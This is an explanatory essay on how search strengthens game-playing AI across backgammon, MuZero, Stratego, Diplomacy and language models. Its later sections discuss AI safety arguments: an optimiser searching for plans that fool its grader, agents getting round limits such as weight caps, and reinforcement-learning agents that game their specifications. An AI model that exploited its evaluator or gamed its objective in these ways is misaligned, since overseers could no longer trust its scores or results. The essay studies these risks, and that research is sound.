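Go and chess suit search unusually well. The program has the exact rules and the full board position, and it can often spend seconds or minutes on a move. Other games lack one or more of these advantages, and the benefit of search varies widely among them.

### Backgammon

The earliest measurements come from backgammon. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, Tesauro and Galperin (1996) added look-ahead to programs of widely varying strength, which they called base players. The strongest was TD-Gammon, a neural network that had learned from self-play and chose the move leading to the position it rated highest. For each legal move, the program with look-ahead played the game on from there many times with random dice, using the base player to move for both sides. It then chose the move with the best average result. This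 method builds no tree, because it follows only the moves the base player would make.

The test measured the average number of points lost per move, compared with the best move, over about 800 positions. An ordinary win is worth one point.

| Base player | Loss per move alone | Loss with look-ahead | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5-fold |
| Simple network | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2-fold |
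| Simple network with extra inputs | 0.0291 | 0.0075 | 3.9-fold |
| Smaller version of TD-Gammon | 0.0152 | 0.0032 | 4.8-fold |
| TD-Gammon | 0.0120 | 0.0018 | 6.6-fold |

Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the world's best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move, so look-ahead probably took both versions of TD-Gammon past that level. The last row is the least reliable, because the correct answers for the test came from TD-Gammon's own simulated games. In full games against TD-Gammon, the simple network lost by 0.52 points per game without look-ahead and roughly broke even when it used look-ahead.

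Look-ahead generally removed a larger share of the mistakes of stronger base players, as it did for Leela's stronger networks in chess endgames. But it took a lot of computation. Good candidate moves often differ by only about 0.01 points, and telling them apart despite the randomness of the dice takes 10,000 or more simulated games per candidate. The program dropped unpromising moves early but still needed about a million base-player decisions to choose one move. The two versions of TD-Gammon were too slow for that, so the program stopped their simulated games after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's evaluation of the position reached.

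### MuZero with and without search

MuZero searches with a learned model instead of the game's rules, so the same method works for board games and video games. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it in Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds, and the trained program kept getting stronger as they raised its search time to 10 seconds. Across 57 Atari games, extra search improved the score only slightly, and the gain levelled off at around 100 simulations.

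MuZero also played Atari well from its policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had already gained the benefits of search during training, and that the learned model may be less accurate in Atari than in Go. R2D2, an earlier program that has no model and does no search, reached a median score of 1,921% of a human tester's, compared with 2,041% for MuZero. However, MuZero did better in 42 of the 57 games.

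Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured what search contributes at each stage. They trained MuZero on eight tasks and compared its scores with and without search during play. In the last column, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of full MuZero.

| Task | With search | Without search | Share of full score |
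|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 620 | 203 | 33% |
| 9×9 Go, games won against Pachi | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 788 | 692 | 88% |
| Sokoban, puzzles solved | 97% | 85% | 88% |
| Ms. Pacman | 45,347 | 41,960 | 93% |
| Cheetah (running) | 886 | 840 | 95% |
| Minipacman | 310 | 300 | 97% |
| Hero | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100% |

The Go result corresponds to a gain of about 230 Elo points from 150 simulations. The searchless player sampled its actions from the policy's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one, so the table may overstate what search added.

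Search contributed more during training than at playing time. A version of MuZero that looked only one step ahead in training, and not at all when playing, reached a median of 47% of full MuZero's score. Using deeper search to produce the policy's training targets raised this to 69%. Using it only to choose actions during training gave 67%, and using it for both gave 90%. Search at playing time added the last ten points, but in Go it added 44 of the 100.

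### Following the value network without the policy

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search that ignores the policy. It tries every action at one depth before going deeper, passes the highest value it has seen back to the root, and picks the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even when the program used the real game instead of the learned model.

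In Sokoban, five steps of breadth-first search evaluate each of the five possible actions once, which amounts to one-move value play. The program did far worse this way than by following its policy. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the failure to large errors in the value network for actions that the policy rarely takes. The search used the real game, so a faulty model of the game can't be the cause. The failure is close to edge instantiation, because the program selected the overrated actions itself, without an opponent setting a trap.

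In chess, by contrast, one-move value play beats the policy by 72 to 215 Elo points. Training data may explain the difference. A Sokoban player that solves most of its puzzles rarely reaches the positions that follow a bad move, whereas chess networks have learned from many millions of varied positions, including ones where a player has just blundered. Neither set of experiments tested this explanation.

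### Poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy

Hidden information makes search harder because the value of a move depends on what the player would have done with other cards. If a player makes large bets only with strong hands, opponents will fold and the bets will win little. A program therefore has to consider the hands it might have held to work out the best play for the hand it holds.

In two-player Texas hold'em this is manageable, because a player holds one of only 1,326 possible hands. Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at the no-limit version, worked out a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then solved the rest of each hand in more detail as it was played. Brown and Sandholm (2017) report in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that repeating this step during a hand greatly reduced the strategy's exploitability, which is how much a perfect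 opponent could win against it. Pluribus, a later program for poker with more than two players, also searched during play.

Diplomacy has seven players who secretly write orders for all their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit has about 26 valid orders on average, so a player with several units has far too many combinations to list. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to imitate people and then added a search called SearchBot. It considers only the combinations to which the policy assigns the highest probability, plays each on for two or three turns and scores the result with a value network. It then looks for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own orders.

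Seven equally good players would each score 14.3% on average. One copy of the policy without search scored no more than 1% against six copies of SearchBot. In anonymous online games against people, SearchBot averaged 26.6% and ranked 17th of 901 players. It usually took 2 to 20 minutes per turn.

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and try to reach the maximum joint score of 25. One strong policy for two players averages 24.08 points, and adding search raises this to 24.61, according to *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020). The policy alone was already less than a point below the maximum, and search recovered more than half of that gap. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, found that their more powerful search had a clearer advantage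 over an earlier one in a harder variant with fewer hints than in the normal game. They think the policy for the normal game was already too strong to leave much room for improvement.

Search can also work in games with hidden information when the program has learned nothing about the game. In Fog of War chess, players can't see most of the opponent's pieces. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a superhuman player that combines search with the evaluation function Stockfish uses for ordinary chess. Obscuro runs on consumer hardware.

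### Strong play from a policy alone

Gray and colleagues note that nearly every major success in game-playing AI had used search, with real-time strategy games as the main exception. OpenAI Five in Dota 2 and DeepMind's AlphaStar in StarCraft II reached expert level or better by running a trained policy without search. Players in these games act continuously instead of taking turns, and they can't see much of what their opponents are doing.

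A more recent real-time example is Generals.io, a strategy game in which players capture territory on a partly hidden map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer policy for seven days on four graphics processors. The policy came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months of public play and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

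Stratego is turn-based, so time pressure does not rule out search. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, with more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepMind's DeepNash reached a top-three ranking on the Gravon website without search. Its network has a value output, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but the program chooses its moves with the policy.

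The ranking made DeepNash look stronger than it was. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that most serious players had left Gravon by then, and that the site's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

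### Adding search to Stratego

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, a Stratego program that uses search. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

Before each move, a "belief network" generates many guesses at the opponent's hidden pieces. The program tries each candidate move from these guesses, continues the game with its policy moving for both sides, and averages the value network's estimates of the positions it reaches. It then shifts its policy towards the moves with the best averages. Apart from the belief network, the procedure is close to the one Tesauro and Galperin used for TD-Gammon.

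| Ataraxos | Seconds per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| 200 continuations, 10 moves deep | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| 1,000 continuations, 40 moves deep | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| Same search, beliefs based on random play | 1.07 | 2,148 |
| Same search, no penalty for departing from the policy | 1.26 | 1,733 |

The search that Ataraxos used against Niemeijer took about 300 times as much computation as the policy alone and added 123 rating points, which corresponds to an expected score of 67% against the policy. KataGo gained more than twice as many points from eight simulations. The comparison is rough because good Stratego play involves a lot of deliberate randomness, which Sokota and colleagues warn can compress rating differences.

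The policy was already very strong without search. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces each, it beat three of the four top-ranked people in 50-game matches. The closest match was against Niemeijer, who is also first in that ranking. The policy won 26 games, drew 3 and lost 21. With search, the program beat him by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws, although by then he had practised against its style.

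The last row of the table is the most relevant to edge instantiation. Ataraxos chooses its move from the probabilities π that maximise

q·π − α KL(π, ρ) − β KL(π, p)

Here q gives the estimated value of each move, p is the policy and ρ is a nearly random way of playing. As in the formula for AlphaZero's search, the KL terms are penalties, here for departing from ρ and from p. Sokota and colleagues set α to 0.002 and β to 0.02. Setting β to zero removed the penalty for departing from the policy, and the program's rating fell to 362 points below that of the policy alone.

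Suppose two moves have the same probability under both p and ρ, and their estimated values differ by 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to one percentage point in the estimated chance of winning. With both penalties, the program favors the higher-valued move by e^(0.02/0.022), or about 2.5 to 1. Without the policy penalty, the ratio is e^(0.02/0.002), or about 22,000 to 1.

Sokota and colleagues explain the drop by overfitting. The estimates assume that both sides play like Ataraxos's own policy, so a search that relies on them fully finds moves that exploit that policy's weaknesses but fail against other opponents. Random error in the averages may also contribute, because a search that almost always picks the highest-scoring move can pick a bad one that was overestimated by chance. Predictability may contribute too, since a program that always plays its top-scoring move makes its pieces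 easier for the opponent to guess. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but it shows that the same estimates can help or do serious harm depending on how far the search is allowed to move from the policy.

### Language models playing board games

A language model can search in two ways. Another program can run a tree search and call the model to evaluate positions, or the model can write out the search as text. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at DeepMind tried both in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024). They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on text records of four games. Given a position, the model lists legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. It can also write the position that follows a move, so the chess search needed no separate program to apply the rules.

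The table gives the Elo points that external search added over playing the model's top-rated move.

| Game | 100 simulations | 500 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 118 | 275 |
| Chess960 | 164 | 293 |
| Hex | 171 | 335 |
| Connect Four | 244 | 347 |

About 50 of these points in chess, and 65 in Chess960, come from a better way of reading the model's scores, which also helps without search. When the model used this method both with and without search, 2,000 simulations added 340 points in chess. The model with search is far too slow for blitz chess, so its converted rating of about 3,200 on a blitz scale reflects the quality of its moves, not how it would do in a real blitz game.

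For the internal version, Schultz and colleagues trained the model on search trees written out as text. The model then wrote a tree, up to two moves deep and four moves wide, before choosing a move. It played better with larger trees. In one example, it first rated a weak move highest, then found the only winning move by writing out the replies. The trees had the requested shape in 99.6% of tested positions. This is a search guided by an evaluator, even though it happens within one model's output, so a system can search without an outside search program.

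In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters on several kinds of chess data, then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. Training on examples of alpha-beta search written out in words made the model worse. The researchers suggest that the text contained too much repetitive wording and too few informative moves.

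Two simpler kinds of data worked best. A model became strong when trained to name the best move immediately, but its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. A model trained to give the best sequence of four to six moves did about equally well, and its reasoning matched its choices. The first result is a reason not to treat a model's text as a record of its search, because the move may come from a policy-like judgement that doesn't depend on the text. In April 2026, Dionisopoulos and colleagues knew of no language model that had reached competition-level chess through written reasoning, though later models may have done so.

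### When search pays

Accurately predicting what follows a move seems to matter most. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's learned model with the real game, its Ms. Pacman score more than doubled after 625 simulations, while the same amount of search with the learned model brought no clear gain. Part of the improvement came from hidden information, because searching with the real game revealed when the ghosts would become dangerous again. Across all the tasks they tested this way, the real game added only about two percentage points at the median. A model can replace the actual rules, as the chess-playing language model shows, but it has to be nearly as reliable.

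Search can help even when a game has many legal moves. Go has the most legal moves of the board games measured here and some of the largest gains, and Diplomacy has too many to list. In both games, the policy narrows the choice to a few candidates. Breadth-first search failed in Sokoban even though the game has only five actions, which suggests that a good policy matters more than having few legal moves.

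Search can also improve play when there is no single decisive line, as there is in chess puzzles. In backgammon, look-ahead removed most of TD-Gammon's mistakes, even though the best moves differ by a hundredth of a point and the dice prevent most forced sequences.

Time limits can make search impossible or impractical. SearchBot takes minutes per turn, which is far too slow for StarCraft II. A developer can also use more computation in training so that the program needs less during play, as in Hex. But time pressure can't explain the small gains from search in Atari, because the researchers' version of the game pauses while the program searches.

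Search still improves play in games with hidden information, as poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy show, but it takes more computation and its estimates depend on guesses about other players. The Diplomacy agent SearchBot scored highest against copies of its own policy, whose moves it could predict best. Tests against the same policy therefore probably overstate how much search helps against other opponents, and this may also be true in Go.

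Several of these conditions occur together, and the published comparisons can't separate their effects. Dota 2 and StarCraft II combine real-time play, hidden information and very large numbers of possible actions. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar show that a policy can reach a high level under those conditions, but search might still have made them stronger. DeepNash also played without search, partly because researchers thought it impractical with so many hidden pieces, but Ataraxos later gained from it.

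The way a policy learns is another confounding factor. The policies of AlphaZero and MuZero learned to imitate a search, whereas Ataraxos's policy learned from games it played without search, which may have left less for search to correct. Its gain of 123 points from search could therefore be small because of hidden information, the training method or the fact that its search adjusts the policy only once. Sokota and colleagues note that making only one adjustment limits how much the search can improve play, however much computation it uses.

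## Whether capable AI systems will keep an evaluator for search to maximise

Some AI safety researchers treat game programs as a clue to how more capable AI systems will work. One of them, Steven Byrnes, asked on the forum LessWrong whether a fully trained AlphaZero would play like a professional, an amateur or a child if someone switched off its tree search. He wanted a data point for a debate about how powerful an AI can be without searching through a model of its environment.

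The replies ranged from International Master, the chess title below grandmaster, to professional level, partly because some people were thinking of chess and others of Go. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, pointed to AlphaGo Zero's network, which was nearly as strong as the program that beat Fan Hui. Gwern later added that one could use Jones's Hex results to calculate how much extra training would close the rest of the gap.

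In another exchange with Byrnes, Gwern argued that the network provides almost all of the playing strength and that tree search mostly corrects its occasional misjudgements. Gwern suggested that a larger network trained with 10 to 1,000 times the compute could match MuZero without search. Jones's estimate for Hex, about 200 times, is within that range. But "occasional" is an understatement for Go, where a long search replaced the first choice of KataGo's strongest tested network in about four out of ten positions.

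The argument from these results to AI risk has five steps:

1. Search makes a given network much stronger.
2. Developers will pay for that strength.
3. A search needs an evaluator that is separate from the process that proposes options.
4. Highly capable AI systems will therefore contain a search that looks for whatever an evaluator scores highly.
5. Such systems are exposed to edge instantiation.

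Game experiments test the first claim directly. They also give some evidence on whether the evaluator has to be separate and whether search exploits its errors. They give almost no evidence on what developers will pay for outside games, or on whether this kind of search works on tasks without exact rules.

### Paying for search or for training

Search clearly adds strength to a given network in Go and chess, though it added much less in most Atari games. It's less clear that developers will use it, because extra training can produce the same strength. A company whose network will make billions of decisions may prefer to train it for longer once than to run a search for every decision.

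Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the two options names in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). Direct optimisation works out a fresh answer to every problem. In a game, if U(s,a) is the estimated value of move a in position s, the program solves

a* = argmax U(s,a)

each time it has to move. Amortised optimisation fits a network f, with weights φ, to a large set of solved examples (sᵢ, aᵢ), by making the total error

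Σ L( f_φ(sᵢ), aᵢ )

as small as possible. L measures how far the network's answer is from the example's. Afterwards the program simply plays f_φ(s). The name comes from spreading the cost of the examples and the training over all later uses. Policy-only play is amortised, a plain tree search is direct, and Millidge describes AlphaGo as a hybrid with direct optimisation at its core.

With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser would find the best possible answer, while an amortised one would still only predict, as accurately as possible, what answers like those in its training examples look like. AlphaZero gets around this limit by using search to produce better training examples than its network could produce alone.

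The main reply to the training objection is that better networks gain from search too. AlphaGo Zero gained more from it than the original AlphaGo did, and KataGo's weak and strong networks gained about equally from each doubling of search. A developer who wants the strongest possible system therefore has reason to use both, because the best network with search beats the best network alone, at least until play is nearly perfect. The reply is somewhat weaker for chess, where rating gains flatten sooner, but Leela's developers still use search in competition.

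A developer could also use search to train its next model, without selling the search to users. In a January 2025 comment on OpenAI's o1, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers, Gwern wrote that much of the point of such a model is "not to deploy it, but to generate training data for the next model" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Each problem o1 solves can become a training example for its successor once the dead ends are removed from the reasoning. Gwern expects the gains from extra computation at the time of use to come quickly and soon level off, so that further progress needs a better model.

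AlphaZero learns in much the same way, and in MuZero search contributed more during training than during play on most tasks. If language models follow this pattern, developers will use a great deal of search, but mostly for training in their own labs. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that the consequences for regulation depend on whether computation serves outside users or is used for training.

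Developers have also been willing to pay for extra computation when a model is used. In early 2025, running OpenAI's o3 at its highest setting cost roughly $3,000 for a single puzzle from the reasoning test ARC-AGI. This is evidence that people will pay for strength on hard problems, but not evidence about tree search in particular, because o3's extra computation went mainly into longer reasoning.

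### How separate the evaluator is

A search has to compare the options it finds, so something must score them. AlphaGo scored positions with a value network and rollouts, and used a policy network to propose moves. *Is AlphaGo Actually a Consequentialist Utility Maximizer?* (2023), a question on LessWrong, asks why the program needs the policy network at all. If the search works out the consequences of each move and the value network estimates the chance of winning, choosing the move with the best estimate ought to be enough.

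One explanation is that the policy network saves computation by ranking all the moves in a single run. The question's author preferred an explanation based on errors in the value network. If a position is lost but the value network still gives it some chance of winning, moves that preserve this error will score higher than moves that improve the real chances but correct the error. A policy network trained on sensible moves would steer the search away from moves that merely preserve the error. That would make the policy a defence against edge instantiation, but the AlphaGo experiments didn't test for this effect, and most replies favoured the simpler explanation that the policy saves computation.

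The replies also pointed out that the best move to examine may not be the best move to play. A type of move that occasionally wins the game is worth examining, even if its average result is poor. AlphaGo Zero and KataGo therefore train their policies on visit counts. So proposing moves and evaluating them are separate tasks, and these programs play best when they do both.

AI systems don't need a second network to have an evaluator that search can maximise. In AlphaZero, as Silver and colleagues designed it, the value and policy outputs share nearly all their weights. They are still separate enough to disagree, and edge instantiation requires only a score and a step that picks whatever scores highest. In the puzzles where Leela's T82 network found a winning move and then dropped it, the value output nearly always rated that move above the one played. Sharing weights could make errors harder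 to catch. If the shared layers represent a ring of stones incorrectly, the policy will favour the wrong moves and the value output will rate them highly.

A better objection is that accounts of edge instantiation usually assume a search that maximises a fixed score, whereas retraining through self-play keeps correcting AlphaZero's scores for positions it overrates. But developers normally freeze a network before release, and anyone can then run a much deeper search on it.

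A search could also do without a learned value. Early AlphaGo scored positions partly by playing games to the end, and a search that reaches the end of a game needs only the rules to score the result. Outside games, a program can run tests on computer code or have a proof checker verify each step of a proof. These checks are still evaluators, because a search can select whatever passes them. Their errors are rarer and easier to find than a learned value's, but they may cover only part of what the developer wants. For example, Gwern has noted that a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is worth proving.

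Gwern and Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, have disagreed about what AlphaZero's search maximises. Gwern argues that tree search converges on the true result of the game as the tree grows, so errors in the value output stop mattering and the network is only a store of past search results. Turner thinks this would be right if most of the program's power came from searching directly on game results. But AlphaZero searches on a learned estimate, so the trained system may be maximising something that only correlated with winning in the past.

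Gwern's account fits endgames, where a longer search eventually reached positions decided by the rules and corrected Leela's mistake. In the middle of a Go game, the end is too far away for search to reach. Even with ten million simulations per move, KataGo still lost most of its games to the cyclic attack, so for practical purposes its search was maximising the network's estimate.

### Turner's case against maximising a grader's output

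Turner has also disputed the inference that, because search is useful, capable systems will be built around maximising a score. Turner and Baker's *Don't Design Agents Which Exploit Adversarial Inputs* (2022) considers AI designs in which an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" rates them. Suppose a developer wants diamonds, and the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the actor's only aim is a high rating, it is "positively searching for adversarial inputs which fool the grader", because a plan that fools the grader can get a higher rating than any plan the grader rates accurately.

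One thought experiment compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard. The other cares only about making plans that his model of his mother would rate highly. At first the two behave alike. Then the second child discovers that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that plans involving the teacher get slightly better ratings, so he spends less time working and more time near the gym. If he became intelligent enough, he might find a string of meaningless symbols that makes his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of eight or nine.

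A statistical effect called the optimiser's curse is behind the story. If someone rates n options with some error and picks the top one, its rating is probably too high, and the overestimate tends to grow with n. If all the options are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution, the top rating is too high by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations when n is 10, 2.5 when n is 100 and 4.9 when n is a million.

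With errors of that kind, the curse grows slowly and the chosen option is no worse than the others. Turner and Baker's pessimism depends on a different kind of error, in which a few plans in a very large set score enormously well for bad reasons. They think any grader people can build will have such plans among its possible inputs. In *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans* (2022), Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence.

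Go programs are much less exposed to this problem. A value output can't return ten million, because the highest value it can give is a certain win. Turner and Baker expect that such a limit wouldn't be enough in the real world, where many bad plans might share the maximum score. In principle, many bad Go positions could share it too, and KataGo did rate lost positions as nearly certain wins, but the worst result is a lost game. Turner also expects the problem to be "pretty tame" when an agent chooses single actions from a small set. Choosing a Go move fits that description, though a search could examine a vast number of move sequences.

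Turner accepts that capable agents will plan, but denies that they need to be motivated by the scores their plans receive. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the most enjoyable isn't a "grader-optimiser" in his sense, because the aim is a good day and not a high rating. He also describes at length how a child who values hard work might leave a conversation about video games because it would distract him in class. The account is coherent, but it only describes how such a mind could work. When a commenter asked how to give an AI such values, Turner pointed to an earlier, untested proposal for training an agent that cares about diamonds.

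In the LessWrong discussion of Turner and Baker's essay, one commenter wrote that an AI that doesn't pick the highest-scoring option "will lose a fair fight" against one that does. Turner replied that the commenter had it backwards, because an agent that considers every possible plan wastes computation, some of it on protecting its own evaluator from plans that would fool it. The agent would do better, he said, to rule out most plans without examining them.

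Both views have some support in games. MuZero played very badly when researchers made it try every action and choose the one with the highest value, and Ataraxos fell below its own policy when its search could depart freely from that policy. But both programs played better with a search that stayed close to the policy, so competition in these games rewards selective search.

The commenter then asked whether a selective search was still maximising, only over fewer plans, noting that people consider few plans and still fall for scams and join cults. Turner answered that in most such cases other people had designed the ideas to win converts, and that an agent that understands the danger will try to avoid thoughts that would mislead it. The commenter thought that many harmful ideologies came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions.

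The Go evidence somewhat supports Turner's view, since the worst known failures needed a specially trained opponent. But MuZero failed in the puzzle game Sokoban without an outside opponent, because its own search picked out overrated actions.

Another commenter proposed replacing the strict maximum with a softer choice, in which an option's probability is proportional to e^(score/T) and the "temperature" T controls how much small differences count. The search would then stop selecting for noise among nearly equal options. The reply was that this doesn't help when one bad option scores much higher than the rest. With T = 0.02, roughly the strength of the combined penalties in Ataraxos, an option that scores 0.02 higher than another is just under three times as likely to be chosen. An option that scores 0.5 higher is about 70 billion times as likely. A softer choice therefore protects against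 small errors in the evaluator but not against the large ones involved in edge instantiation.

### Open-ended tasks and language models

Generalising from games to capable AI systems is probably the weakest step in the argument. A Go program can compute exactly what position each move leads to, but an assistant that writes an email or plans a merger has no simulator to show what would follow. Millidge notes that planning has been extremely effective in narrow, known domains such as board games, but has worked poorly where there are very many possible actions, a lot of chance or hidden information. Continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, are also hard to represent in a search tree.

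Millidge forecast that "a primarily amortized hybrid architecture is most likely", though he was "highly uncertain". His reasons were that amortisation saves so much computation and that people seem to work that way. People mostly act from habit in familiar situations and plan when a problem is new and important. In a 2024 comment on Turner's *Many Arguments for AI X-Risk Are Wrong*, he expected AI to develop towards hybrids like AlphaGo and thought most of the danger would come from them.

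The mixture matters because Millidge expects the two parts to fail differently. With enough computation, a direct optimiser can "exhibit behaviour that diverges arbitrarily from its previous behaviour". An amortised system tends to stay near its training examples, so its developers can influence it by choosing the data as well as the score. Game results are consistent with the claim about direct optimisers, since a longer search can lead to a different move from the one the network rates highly. The claim about amortised systems has exceptions. Policy-only networks also play badly in unfamiliar positions, and KataGo's policy-only network lost every game to the cyclic attack.

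Current language models are the best available test of the argument, though they fit it only loosely. In Patel's interview *Eric Jang* (2026), Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo from scratch, explains why its tree search is unlikely to transfer directly to language models. A Go player has at most 362 choices per move, whereas the number of possible next sentences is practically unlimited, and the result of adding one is much harder to predict than the result of placing a stone.

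The reasoning models of 2025 did better when they reasoned for longer, without using tree search. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1, had little success scoring individual reasoning steps or searching over them. It let the model write freely and rewarded attempts that reached the right answer. Microsoft did use tree search in rStar-Math, a system for solving mathematics problems. A second model scored the steps, and Microsoft then trained small models on the solutions the search found. Many systems in 2025 and 2026 also write several candidate answers and use a test, a vote or a scoring model to choose one.

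Selecting the best of several answers is a shallow search with an evaluator. If a system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, no answer can become more than n times as likely as it was in a single attempt. An answer that the model would give once in a million attempts therefore has at most a 0.0016% chance of being selected from 16. With a million attempts, that answer would appear at least once about 63% of the time, and the system would choose it if the scoring model overrated it enough. The risk of choosing an overrated answer therefore depends on how many candidates a developer generates, much as it depends on the number of simulations in AlphaZero.

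Longer reasoning is harder to classify. A model may write down an approach, then a problem with it, then another approach, which resembles a search. Millidge regards written reasoning as a basic form of direct optimisation. But the same network produces both the ideas and the assessments of them, and no separate program picks the highest score. Researchers don't know whether the network contains something like an internal evaluator, even for chess, where they have looked for one and haven't found it.

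A commenter on *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to Be Adversarially Robust?* distinguished language models that imitate people from reinforcement learning systems. The language models have no planning module, so nothing in them searches for inputs that would fool an evaluator, but the commenter couldn't think of a reinforcement learning design strong enough for general intelligence that wouldn't search. Reasoning models have made this distinction less clear, because reinforcement learning made them stronger without adding a planner.

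Given these models, along with OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played without search, the claim that capable systems *must* search over an evaluator's scores is too strong. A more defensible claim is that developers have good reason to generate many candidates and select among them where answers can be checked easily and reliably, as in mathematics and programming. Where no such check exists, more search may help less, because the system will increasingly select answers that score well without being good.

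### When no rule defines the right score

If a system does contain such a search, Yudkowsky argues that it will go wrong, and not only through errors of estimation. According to *Edge instantiation*, maximising a score also tends to distort whatever the score leaves out. Suppose an AI's goal is to produce as many smiling faces as it can. The score leaves out the size of a face, so the best solution is to fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces, because smaller faces leave room for more of them.

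The argument makes two assumptions that games can't test. One is that a capable agent can have almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't make it do what people meant. The other is that human values are too complex to write down in full. If they were simple, a developer could specify them exactly, and the highest-scoring outcome would be the one people want.

Yudkowsky also argues that obvious fixes fail. If the agent that floods a workplace while filling a cauldron is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build other machines to carry the water. If its score is 1 when the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, it may still build the machines to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. These are thought experiments, and they assume an agent that can carry out such plans. Yudkowsky expects the problem to be much milder in weaker agents, which have few extreme options.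 If he is right, good behaviour in a limited system is poor evidence that a more capable one will behave well.

Go and chess may considerably understate the danger of using search to maximise an evaluator. Longer searches generally improve play in these games, where the value network estimates the chance of winning. The rules define winning exactly, and it is also what the developers want. The network can misjudge who will win, but every finished game reveals the true result, which self-play can use to correct it. A score for human wishes may predict people's approval badly, and their approval may also differ from what is good for them. Self-play can't correct these errors because no final position shows what the score should have been.

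In Go, the score a program follows can differ slightly from the one a human player might assume, though the difference does no harm there. Programs that are ahead often give up territory to make their win safer, because the usual score counts the win and ignores the margin. These moves would look strange to a player who wanted to win by as much as possible. Some losses to adversarial programs also depended on computer scoring rules that differ from the way people count.

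The best reason for optimism from games is that the policy prior limits how far the search strays in both AlphaZero and Ataraxos. If the policy reflects what sensible people do, the search will mostly choose among sensible options. *Edge instantiation* lists limited optimisation of this general kind as one possible solution. The others are giving the agent a complete account of human values and making it avoid large effects on the world.

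The protection has two weaknesses. In AlphaZero, the penalty for departing from the prior shrinks as the search grows, so a developer who adds search to gain strength also weakens the limit. The second weakness is that developers tune the penalty for results. In Ataraxos, the setting that wins games also happens to restrain the search, because trusting the estimates too far loses games. But a system that works for people might get better ratings from them with a weaker penalty even as its actions become worse for them, and tuning would then weaken the penalty. Turner and Baker raise a related doubt about methods that sample from a trusted range of plans instead of maximising, because someone still has to choose the range and decide how selective to be.

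Removing the search from the finished system would not be enough either if training had optimised the system for a flawed score. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended result, like a student who copies homework to get a good mark. Agents trained by reinforcement learning do this, and they don't need to search for the loophole when they act because they learned to exploit it during training.

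Researchers disagree about how closely this resembles the danger from search. Turner distinguishes the two, because rewards in training shape an agent's habits without necessarily giving it the goal of earning rewards. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, considers AI "helpers" that assess a main system. It argues that a helper is more likely to be exploited when the main system trains on its output than when it only inspects the system and its findings don't affect training.

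The two views are compatible, because training on a flawed score can teach a network bad habits even if the network never tries to raise the score. A small example may be the chess network that became more likely to play an overrated queen check after further training.
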